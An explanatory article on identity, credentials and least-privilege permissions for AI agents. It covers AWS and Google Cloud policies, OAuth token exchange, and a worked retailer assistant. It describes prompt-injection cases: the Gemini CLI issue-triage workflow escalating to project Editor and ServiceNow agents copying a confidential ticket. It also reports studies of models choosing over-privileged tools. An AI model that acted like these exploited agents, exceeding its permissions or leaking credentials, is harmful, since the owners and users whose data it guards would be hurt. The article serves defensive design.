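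If a service doesn't check that a token's audience includes it, another recipient of the token can reuse it there. Suppose the assistant identifies itself to an outside parcel-tracking service with a platform token, and the order database accepts any unexpired token with a valid signature from that platform. Someone who breaks into the tracking service could send the assistant's token to the database and read orders. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho also forbid sending a token whose audience includes the Kubernetes interface to outside services, which could use it to act as the workload inside the cluster.

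Short-lived tokens offer little protection if a permanent key can create more of them. Stevens tested an old Google Cloud key that could do this. In Kubernetes, the `serviceaccounts/token` permission lets its holder request tokens for service accounts. Podala Narasimha excludes it from agents' roles, along with permission to read stored secrets or run commands in other pods.

Agents that run in the same container share an identity. If the retailer adds a refund agent to the assistant's container, the platform treats both as one workload, and an attacker who can run code through the assistant can use the refund agent's permissions. Giving the agents different names in the application's settings doesn't help, because the database checks only the token.

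Running agents in separate containers within one pod may not keep their permissions separate. The containers share a service account and a network address, so a metadata server that identifies callers by address will give them the same token. Agents with different permissions should run in separate pods under separate accounts. Podala Narasimha recommends the same for each class of tool server (a program that carries out an agent's tool calls).

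An agent that starts other agents can create this problem while it runs. According to the minutes of an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent coordinating them. To the receiving service, every request appears to come from the coordinator.

### Why short lifetimes don't stop an attacker inside the workload

A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token, but the attacker can sometimes extend that time by exchanging it for another token. For example, an attacker copies the assistant's Kubernetes token at 12:05, ten minutes before it expires. At 12:14 the attacker exchanges it for an access token that lasts an hour, and so has access until 13:14, which is 69 minutes instead of ten. The maximum length of access is therefore the sum of the two lifetimes, unless the token service ends the access token when the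 original would have expired.

Deleting the assistant's pod may not end this access. Kubernetes then treats the pod's token as invalid, but a receiving service detects this only if it checks the token through the cluster's Token Review interface. A service that instead checks the signature with a public key will accept the token until it expires.

An attacker who still controls the running assistant can keep getting valid tokens, because Kubernetes writes a new one to the same file before the old one expires. With 15-minute tokens, the attacker would get at least 288 over three days without interruption. Each renewal passes attestation because the same program is still running in the same pod under the same account, even after a prompt injection changes what the model does.

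*Proof of possession* ties each token to a private key that the caller must use when presenting the token, so a token copied from a log won't work without the key. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho prefer such tokens to bearer tokens, but warn that a flaw in the application can expose the key as well. Special hardware can stop an attacker from copying the key, but not from making requests through the workload that is allowed to use it.

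Kasselman and colleagues propose rechecking the agent and its environment at each renewal and refusing a new credential if something looks wrong. This would help once monitoring had noticed the attack. Otherwise somebody has to stop the workload or remove its permissions, and even then the attacker can use any copied tokens until they expire.

### Workload identities and agent identities in the cloud

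Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have services that connect Kubernetes service accounts to short-lived cloud credentials. Podala Narasimha lists EKS Pod Identity and IAM Roles for Service Accounts at Amazon, Entra Workload ID at Microsoft, and Workload Identity Federation for GKE at Google. These services identify a piece of deployed software whether or not it calls a language model, and the provider's audit log records what the software did.

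The same companies now also offer identities specifically for agents, including Amazon's AgentCore Identity and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that many vendors are also building registries of agents, along with tools for credentials, delegated rights and policies. A registry can show a company which agents it has and who is responsible for them, and delegation lets an agent act for a particular user.

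A separate identity doesn't by itself narrow an agent's permissions or isolate two agents that run in the same container. A buyer should also ask whether each agent has its own credential or one parent account can impersonate them all. Dependence on one provider is another drawback. Benkovich and Valkov, whose platform competes with Amazon's AgentCore, describe AgentCore as tied to Amazon's cloud, with security that customers assemble from several Amazon services.

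The support assistant is one program with one job, so an ordinary workload identity is enough. A dedicated agent identity becomes more useful when a company has many agents or when its agents act for named employees.

### What is standard and what is proposed

A builder can already use every step from attestation to access token, but much of the work on agents is still in draft:

| Technology or document | Status |
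|---|---|
| JWT, X.509 certificates, OAuth 2.0 and its token exchange | Published standards |
| SPIFFE | Published specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, with wide deployment |
| Kubernetes tokens and cloud metadata servers | Established platform features, with details that differ between platforms |
| *Workload Identity Practices* | IETF draft, revised in August 2026, which describes existing practice |
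| New IETF formats for workload credentials and proof of possession | Working-group drafts, unfinished in July 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues' model for agents | Adopted as IETF working-group material by September 2026 |
| NIST's agent identity project | Collecting comments, with a practice guide planned |

IETF drafts can change or lapse, and some would not become standards even if published. *Workload Identity Practices*, for example, is informational and does not define a new protocol.

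In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and uses tools. They argue that existing standards can cover most of its needs. They call static API keys unsuitable for agent identity and require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of the draft's contributors says the industry has enough standards but has "an assembly gap". The draft's contributors work for companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, and several of these companies sell identity products.

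At the July meeting, some participants objected to treating every agent as a workload. One said this confused two definitions, and another asked whether an agent with only a client name and a fixed secret counts as a workload at all. The distinction matters because attestation needs a platform that can verify the program's identity. A company controls such a platform for its own servers, but usually not for an agent on a customer's laptop. The working group still adopted the draft, and a group version has replaced Kasselman and colleagues' text. It is named after their model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved every part.

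Other proposals have less support so far. For example, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), which builds on AIMS, is an individual draft from an Anthropic employee. Anyone can submit such a draft, so a product that claims to follow one may not work with other products.

NIST is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now titles its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, using "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the paper's "AI". The centre has published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, and it still accepts comments, with no deadline.

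The planned guide would show example implementations built with commercial products. At first it would cover only agents inside companies, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST says consumer agents are harder to identify because people often share their passwords with these agents, which makes it hard for a website to distinguish the agent from its user.

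## Writing permissions that fit one job

Separate accounts for the support assistant and its demo limit the damage only if their permissions differ. If an administrator gives both accounts full access to the order database, the retailer gains clearer logs and little else. A tighter policy takes five steps:

1. List the actions the job needs, such as looking up a customer's orders, and find the platform's name for each one.
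2. Name the exact table, model or secret for each action.
3. Add conditions, such as the network a request must come from or the date on which access ends.
4. Cap the account with a limit that later grants cannot exceed.
5. After the software has run for a while, compare its permissions with the access logs and remove those it didn't use.

The list of actions should follow tasks, not the company's departments. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft suggests roles as narrow as "Create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and writing. It also describes how permissions usually grow. A team gives an agent read-only access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broad write access instead of working out the few changes it needs to make.

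Naming exact resources matters because permissions granted at one level also apply to everything below it. On Google Cloud, an account with a role on a whole project has that role on everything in it. Google Cloud warns that a narrower rule on a single machine doesn't take the wider access away.

### The assistant's policy and a typical demo policy

Suppose the retailer uses Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its orders are in DynamoDB, an AWS database, and the assistant calls its model through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts models, so it needs no provider key. The only secret it still needs is the ticket-system token. On AWS, the assistant's service account is a *role*, whereas on Google Cloud a role is a bundle of permissions. This policy would let the assistant do its job:

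```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["dynamodb:GetItem", "dynamodb:Query"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/orders",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-production"}} },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID",
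      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-production"}} },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:111122223333:secret:ticket-token-a1B2c3",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-production"}} }
  ]
}
```

The `Version` line identifies the edition of AWS's policy language and stays the same when the policy changes. Each statement allows certain actions on one resource, whose full name includes the service and the region.

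The first statement covers the order table. `GetItem` fetches one row, and `Query` fetches the rows that share a key. If that key is the customer number, a caller has to supply one to see any orders. The policy leaves out `Scan`, which reads a whole table without a key, so a thief would have to know or guess customer numbers to copy everything. It also omits every write action.

The second statement lets the assistant call one model, so a thief cannot switch to a more expensive one. The third lets it read the ticket-system token but not change it or read any other secret.

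The condition on each statement requires the request to come from the production network. AWS can check this only for requests that use a private connection from that network, which the retailer has to set up for each service. A thief who copies the assistant's token to a laptop outside the network then can't use the permissions in these statements. The condition doesn't hinder an attacker who steers the assistant by prompt injection, because the assistant still sends those requests from the production network.

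A demo often gets something closer to this, because it works at the first attempt:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["dynamodb:*", "bedrock:*", "secretsmanager:*",
                 "lambda:*", "iam:PassRole"],
      "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

| Part of the policy | Why the developer included it | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| `dynamodb:*` | The demo reads orders | Changing or deleting any table |
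| `bedrock:*` | The demo calls one model | Calling any available model and changing the service's settings |
| `secretsmanager:*` | The demo reads one token | Reading, changing or deleting every secret |
| `lambda:*` | The demo has one helper function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs | Deploying and running new code |
| `iam:PassRole` | The helper function needs a role | Giving new code a more powerful role |
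| `"Resource": "*"` | The developer doesn't have to look up names | All of the above on every resource in the AWS account, including future ones |

The combination of `lambda:*` and `iam:PassRole` is the most dangerous part. Anyone with this policy can write a function, attach an administrator's role to it and run it, as long as Lambda is allowed to assume that role. The sales demo needs only the first two statements of the narrow policy, with the made-up order table in place of `orders`.

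### A cap on later grants

Someone may later add a broad permission to a carefully limited policy. AWS customers can guard against this with a *permissions boundary*, a second policy that sets the maximum permissions for a role. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that the boundary grants no permissions itself. A permission in the role's own policy takes effect only if the boundary also allows it.

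Suppose the retailer's security team uses the narrow policy above as the assistant's boundary. The table shows how AWS would treat several requests from the production network:

| Request | Where the permission comes from | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a row of `orders` | The assistant's policy | Allows it | Allowed |
| Delete a row of `orders` | A broad policy that a developer attached later | Doesn't mention it | Refused |
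| Read the payroll secret | A rule on the secret that names the assistant's role | Doesn't mention it | Refused |
| Read the payroll secret | A rule on the secret that names one session of that role | Doesn't mention it | Allowed |
| Read the payroll secret | The same rule | Explicitly denies it | Refused |

The fourth row is a gap in the cap. Some AWS resources carry their own access rules, and within one AWS account a rule that names a running session of the role bypasses a boundary that is merely silent. An explicit denial always wins, so the security team should add one to the boundary for anything the assistant must never reach:

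```
{ "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "secretsmanager:*",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:eu-west-1:111122223333:secret:ticket-token-a1B2c3" }
```

`NotResource` means every resource except the one named, so this statement blocks all secrets other than the ticket-system token.

Anyone who can edit or remove a permissions boundary can lift the limit it sets. AWS's worked example therefore denies both actions to an employee who creates accounts for others, and lets that employee create an account only with the approved boundary attached. AWS describes the main use of boundaries as letting developers create roles for their own software without asking an administrator each time, while preventing them from creating a role that exceeds the boundary. Developers can still create a role with every permission the boundary allows, so it must allow only permissions the company would trust them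 with.

### Trimming with access logs

Most accounts have far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

Suppose the assistant has answered 2,000 tickets a day for 90 days. The log records 180,000 uses of `Query` and none of `GetItem`, so the retailer can remove the `GetItem` permission. On Google Cloud, the Policy Simulator lets an administrator check the effect of such a change before making it.

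A log records what the software did, which can differ from what it needs. If a job such as the annual stocktake needs access only once a year, the retailer can remove the standing permission and grant it each year with an end date. A permission that an agent uses but doesn't need is harder to notice. If the agent habitually uses a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, the log makes the powerful permission look necessary. Someone who knows the job should therefore review the permissions the agent uses as well as those it doesn't.

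### Permissions that reach further than they appear to

Some permissions give access to resources that the policy never names:

| Permission | Example | What the holder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonate another account | Google's Service Account Token Creator role | Everything that account can reach |
| Attach another account to a job | Google's Service Account User role, AWS's `iam:PassRole` | The same, by running a job under that account |
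| Edit policies | Google's Project IAM Admin role | Any access in the project, because holders can grant it to themselves |
| Deploy code or change a build | Permission to update a function or a build workflow | The permissions of the account the code runs under |
| Read all secrets | `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` on `*` | Every system whose key is in the vault, including systems outside the cloud |
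| Act for any employee | Google's domain-wide delegation | Files and mail of any user in the company, including its most senior administrators |

Permissions to grant roles or use other accounts are easy to approve by mistake. Google's Project IAM Admin role gives no direct access to data, so it can look safer than a role that reads a table. According to Trend Micro, Google's Service Account User role lets its holder attach another account to a long-running job, while Token Creator lets its holder impersonate the account directly. An attacker with either role can reach the data that account can access.

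Datadog warns that granting either role on a whole project applies it to every service account there, including any created later. Administrators should instead grant the role on a single named account, which Google's setup script for a coding agent did not do.

### From a GitHub issue to Editor access

Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how a stranger could have used the agent's public GitHub repository to take over a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for agents, and published the report on 17 August 2026.

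The repository used Gemini CLI in an automated build workflow to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can submit. The workflow ran the agent in a mode that approves tool calls automatically and gave it the text of each issue. The workflow also signed in to Google Cloud through workload identity federation, which left a credentials file on the build machine. The file contained no permanent key, but anyone who obtained it while the job was running could use it to get access tokens for the workflow's service account.

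Lisichkin first tried to make the workflow's agent read the credentials file and print it in the public log. The model printed about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long but failed to reproduce the rest. During these tests, however, the agent ran a Python program, even though the workflow's settings should have limited it to reading files and printing text.

The settings listed the permitted tools under the old name `coreTools`, but the current version of Gemini CLI read the list only from `tools.core`. It found no list there and allowed every tool. Google had fixed a closely related flaw in April. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), earlier versions ignored the list of permitted tools in automatic mode, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The corrected version enforced the list only under its new name, so this workflow remained vulnerable.

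An attacker who could run any command could send the credentials file to an outside server and sign in as the workflow's service account. That account should have had little access, but Google's setup script had given it the Token Creator role on the whole project. That role let the account impersonate every service account in the project, including the default Compute Engine account, which had the Editor role.

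Lisichkin tested the attack in a copy of the workflow, after loosening the agent's standing instructions so it would reliably attempt the command. The test proves that the configuration faults existed, but it doesn't show how often the original agent would have attempted the command. Lisichkin argues that a determined attacker could have refined the text in a private copy until it worked. A member of Google's bug bounty programme confirmed that the real account had the project-wide role.

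Lisichkin reported the problem on 11 June 2026, and Google had made the main changes by 17 June. It changed the script to confine the Token Creator role to a single service account, tightened the limits on the agent's tools and stopped the agent from reading the credentials file. Google said the project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI issues, so Editor access there would not have extended to its other systems.

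Customers may have had more to lose because Google's documentation directed them to the same script. Downloading the corrected script doesn't remove the project-wide role, so a company that ran the older version should look for that role in its projects.

The workflow already had its own account and used short-lived tokens. If the role had been confined to one account, an attacker in full control of the agent would still have had the workflow's permissions but could not have escalated to Editor.

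Other coding agents have settings that restrict less than their names suggest. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) checked which of 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, three coding agents could bring about in different modes. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the file-editing tool but leaves the agent a command shell, and it permitted the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and permitted 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the tool's other modes. A builder who relies on such a mode should test whether the agent can complete a forbidden action.

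### When nobody knows what an agent will need

Unlike the support assistant, which does the same few things for every ticket, a general coding assistant does different things from one request to the next. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose GitHub token covers all its user's repositories and gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but the user may next ask it to repair a failing build, which means writing code.

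One compromise is to start with narrow access and ask the user to approve each extension. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that this provides much control, because Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. That figure doesn't show how many requests deserved approval, but people who approve nearly everything may not notice a request they should refuse.

No single fixed policy fits every task, but that doesn't justify a broad one, because the owner usually knows what an agent will never need even when its next action is unpredictable. A coding assistant doesn't need to read payroll data or edit access policies, for example, so a permissions boundary can exclude both. Within that boundary, the company can grant permissions for one task at a time.

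On AWS, a program that starts a session under the assistant's role can attach a *session policy*, which narrows the role's permissions for that session. The retailer could use one to limit each ticket's session to rows with the customer's number, and DynamoDB would refuse requests for any other rows. The number has to come from the customer's login, because the text of a ticket could include another customer's number.

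Google Cloud describes a similar arrangement called a token broker. Each part of an application has its own account with narrow permissions, and one trusted component, the broker, issues short-lived tokens for those accounts. The broker needs the Token Creator role, the same one as in the Gemini CLI case, but only on the accounts it serves. The agent must not be able to run code in the broker, or it could issue itself any of those tokens.

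*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) applies the same idea to tools. In its design, a model writes a complete plan before the agent reads any outside text, and the component that carries out the plan receives only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, an instruction injected during the calculation cannot make the agent send an email, because the email tool isn't available yet. The instruction could still alter the content of the planned email. A fixed plan also suits tasks with predictable steps better than tasks like debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last.

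### Elastic privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent's permissions grow and shrink while it works. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more within bounds set by its owner. Each addition is a lease that expires. A ceiling rules out dangerous combinations, such as a session that combines untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things elsewhere. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces all of this, so the limits don't depend on how the model behaves.

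Each lease also draws on a budget, which refills over time. The agent pays for every minute that it holds extra permissions:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here *w* is the power of each permission, with example values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* equals 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. With one of the three properties in the example above, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

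Suppose an agent has to repair a build in a public repository after reading public issues, which count as untrusted text. Read access to the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository also gives the agent a way to send data out, so read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six and gives both up, it uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. If it requested both for 20 minutes at the start, it would use 240.

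In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent collect its user's private code and try to publish it. The budget of 600 units lets the agent hold eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is long enough to copy them, so the budget doesn't prevent the theft. The ceiling blocks the request that would publish the code. It continues to block such requests after the leases end, because the agent may still have the code in its context.

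Parkinson and colleagues got these figures from a simulation with values they chose for illustration, and they have not yet built a prototype. The guarantees hold only if every route to a resource passes through the program that issues credentials, and a tool with its own stored key would bypass that program. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. Companies can already use boundaries as the envelope and expiring sessions as leases, but they would need new software for the budget and the session-wide ceiling.

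### How agents choose between tools

The design also shows the agent how much power each permission grants, in the hope that it will choose the less powerful one. Without such information, many models choose tools with more power than the task needs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had an ordinary one to try.

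Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this choice more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Instructions to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less after repeated errors. Training aimed specifically at this behaviour reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

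In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged selection fell most on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. A note about response times in the same format produced no such drop on any model, so the information about privilege caused the drop.

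With most of the models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error each time and then used a powerful one. The original measure doesn't count that use, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. With both the notes and an instruction to prefer low privilege, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8% with neither.

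A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra guidance. In most of the rest, it stopped and reported the errors. The rates also vary between experiments. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%. Both studies used simulated tools, and neither tested the newest models.

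A builder can act on these results without knowing a particular model's rate. Ordinary code can retry a failed call before the model sees the error, which removes the most common trigger. If the job never needs the powerful tool, the builder should remove the tool from the agent and the matching permission from the agent's account, so the request fails even if the model finds another way to make it.

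## Deciding whose authority an agent uses

A policy that fits an agent's job can still be too broad for the person using the agent. Suppose the retailer has a wholesale team of 250 employees, each responsible for 40 customers. A briefing agent summarises a customer's record before a phone call. Because the agent serves the whole team, its service account can read all 10,000 customer records. When Maria, an employee on the team, asks for a summary, the agent could use its own account, Maria's token, or a token that names both of them and carries only the permissions they both have.

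Maria may read and edit her 40 records, and her token also gives access to her email. The agent's policy allows it only to read customer records.

| Design | What Maria can see through the agent | What the database log records | What a prompt injection can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Any of the 10,000 records | The agent | Reading all 10,000 records |
| Maria's token | Her 40 records | Maria, as if she had made the request herself | Reading and editing her 40 records, and her email |
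| A token that names both | Her 40 records | Maria and the agent | Reading her 40 records |

If the agent uses its own account, Maria can see other employees' customers just by asking, because the database checks only the agent's permissions. The retailer could add a filter that limits each query to the signed-in employee's customers. This works if ordinary code takes the employee's number from the login. But the database can't check that each query includes the filter, so a single tool that omits it exposes all 10,000 records.

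Maria's token keeps the agent within her permissions, but nobody can later tell the agent's actions from hers. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that replaying a user's token this way destroys accountability. The token also gives the agent permissions it doesn't need to write a summary.

When a token names both Maria and the agent, an action should succeed only if each of them is allowed to take it. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap in permissions the effective permission. If the agent's policy excluded five of Maria's 40 customers, the agent could read only the other 35 customers' data for her.

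The figures in the table apply to one employee's session. An attacker who controls the agent's server can copy the token of everyone who uses the agent. If 50 employees ask for summaries in an hour, their tokens together give access to 50 × 40 = 2,000 records.

### How token exchange works

The usual way to get a token that names both parties is OAuth token exchange, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting for the user, from impersonation, in which the recipient cannot tell the agent from the user. For Maria's request, delegation works like this:

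1. Maria signs in, and the application she is using sends the agent a token with Maria as its subject.
2. The agent sends the company's token service Maria's token and its own workload token. It also states which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
3. The token service checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Maria. Maria's token can name the agent in a `may_act` claim, or the service can have its own rule.
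4. The token service decides what to grant and returns a new, short-lived token.
5. The agent presents the new token to the customer database, which applies its rules for Maria and the agent.

The request in step 2 contains these fields:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=MARIAS-TOKEN
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
actor_token=AGENTS-TOKEN
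actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience=customer-database
scope=customers.read
```

The new token contains these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.retailer.example",
  "sub": "maria@retailer.example",
  "act": { "sub": "briefing-agent" },
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The token's subject is Maria, the person the agent is acting for, and its actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience and scope limit the token to reading the customer database, although Maria is also allowed to edit records.

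This token doesn't list Maria's 40 customers, so the database has to look them up from the subject claim. If it checks only the scope, the token gives the agent access to all 10,000 records. The standard defines the request and the response but leaves the decision to each company's policy, so the token service doesn't have to calculate the overlap between Maria's permissions and the agent's. Podala Narasimha therefore wants the servers that run an agent's tools to check both identities themselves.

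A request that omits the actor token can produce an impersonation token, as it does in the standard's own example. If the token service doesn't authenticate the caller, anyone who steals Maria's token can exchange it for others. A request that lists several services and scopes covers every scope at every service, so three scopes and four services make 12 combinations. This is another reason to request a separate token for each service.

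Microsoft's identity service, Entra, offers agents a similar exchange with a different request format. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, Entra rejects a user's token unless its audience is the agent's parent application, so an agent can't exchange a token meant for another service. On Kubernetes, an agent can instead name the user in a request header. Podala Narasimha notes that Kubernetes then applies the user's permissions and records both identities. An administrator must limit which users the agent may name.

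### Okta's payroll test

A token can name the right user and still carry permissions that the user doesn't have. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test with an assistant that could call a server holding salary data. In one setup, the assistant was an ordinary service application that used token exchange to act for the user. In the other, it had its own agent identity and used Cross-App Access, a protocol Okta helped write. The users, their groups and the salary server's policies were the same in both.

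Three users each made three requests, starting with their own salary and then asking for more. The table shows the largest request:

| User | What the user may do | Request | Service application | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, an engineer | Read own salary | Read and change all salaries | Granted | Refused |
| Alice, a pay planner | Read all salaries | Read and change all salaries | Granted | Refused |
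| Bob, head of finance | Read and change all salaries | Read and change all salaries | Granted | Granted |

The service application also got a token to read every salary when that was all Charlie asked for. The decoded token has Charlie as its subject and no actor claim, so a log that recorded only the subject would show Charlie reading the chief executive's pay.

With the agent identity, Okta's identity provider first issued a signed statement that named Charlie and the agent and still listed the excessive permissions. The agent was refused when it tried to exchange that statement for a token to the salary server. The protection therefore depends on the policy applied at the exchange and on how the company registers the agent.

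Okta sells the remedy, and both setups used its authorisation service. The test shows that one plausible configuration ignored the user's limits, but it doesn't show that token exchange always does. The standard allows a token service to refuse such a request, and Microsoft says that an application with delegated access to its Graph interface can reach only what the signed-in user can. A buyer can check any product by signing in as a user with few permissions and asking the agent for something that user isn't allowed to see.

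### Narrowing authority from one agent to the next

Now suppose the briefing agent asks a second agent, the delivery agent, for the addresses of three customers. The delivery agent's own account can read the address in every customer record. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a rule for what each agent in such a chain should receive:

permissions at this step = permissions at the previous step ∩ permissions of this agent's role

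The symbol ∩ means the overlap. Maria can read and edit 40 records, and the briefing agent can read 10,000, so the briefing agent may read those 40 for her. If it passes on access for only the three customers in question, the delivery agent may read three addresses. Trusted software, not the agents' models, has to calculate these permissions.

Like elastic least privilege, Muruaga's system forbids dangerous combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it. The list of forbidden combinations can only grow along the chain. Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9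 in the other.

### How authority widens in practice

The briefing agent may send the delivery agent a message asking for three addresses. If the delivery agent then uses its own account, the request reaches the database from an account allowed to read 10,000 addresses, and the database has no record of Maria. Surapani and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. A hostile email contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through.

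AppOmni, a security firm, demonstrated this kind of widening on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for support tickets. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the attack. The attacker could create tickets but not read other people's, and hid instructions in a new ticket. When an administrator asked a simple ticket-sorting agent to process it, that agent called a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket.

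By default, ServiceNow's platform put agents in the same channel into one team and let them find each other. The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started them, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends separate teams for separate tasks and human approval for powerful tools. The Hacker News (2025) reports that ServiceNow clarified the risks in its documentation and said the system worked as intended.

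Token exchange can record a chain of agents without narrowing what they may do. A token could name the delivery agent as the current actor and, within the same claim, list the briefing agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", so the database must ignore them when deciding on access. The standard also has no common rules for preserving or checking the list over several exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The rules proposed there are still a draft.

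### What agent frameworks do by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether common agent software limits authority between agents. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and considered four threats:

- the agent misuses access it legitimately has, as a confused deputy
- an attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere
- an injected instruction gains permissions that the task doesn't need
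- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has too much access

They first built a basic system in which all agents shared one broad bearer credential and the model decided what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which is unsurprising because nothing outside the model checked its actions.

They then assessed four widely used products by running LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspecting the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the July 2026 authorisation rules for MCP. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen blocked none of the four threats by default. None of them is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add the controls. MCP ties each token to one server, which limits the reuse of stolen tokens, but it has no rule for narrowing authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

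Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. Each time one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent's workload identity. It checks this token on every tool call. The broker blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 attempts to defeat its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

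In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with a shared credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The size of that gap depends on how many actions the researchers included and how small they made each subtask. In real systems too, the broker limits a sub-agent to the actions its task needs, even as the company adds more resources. An injected instruction can still misuse those actions.

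A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, as an attacker inside the agent could. The researchers didn't test the broker with a live model or connect it to any of the four products, and they haven't released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### Why revocation may not reach the last agent

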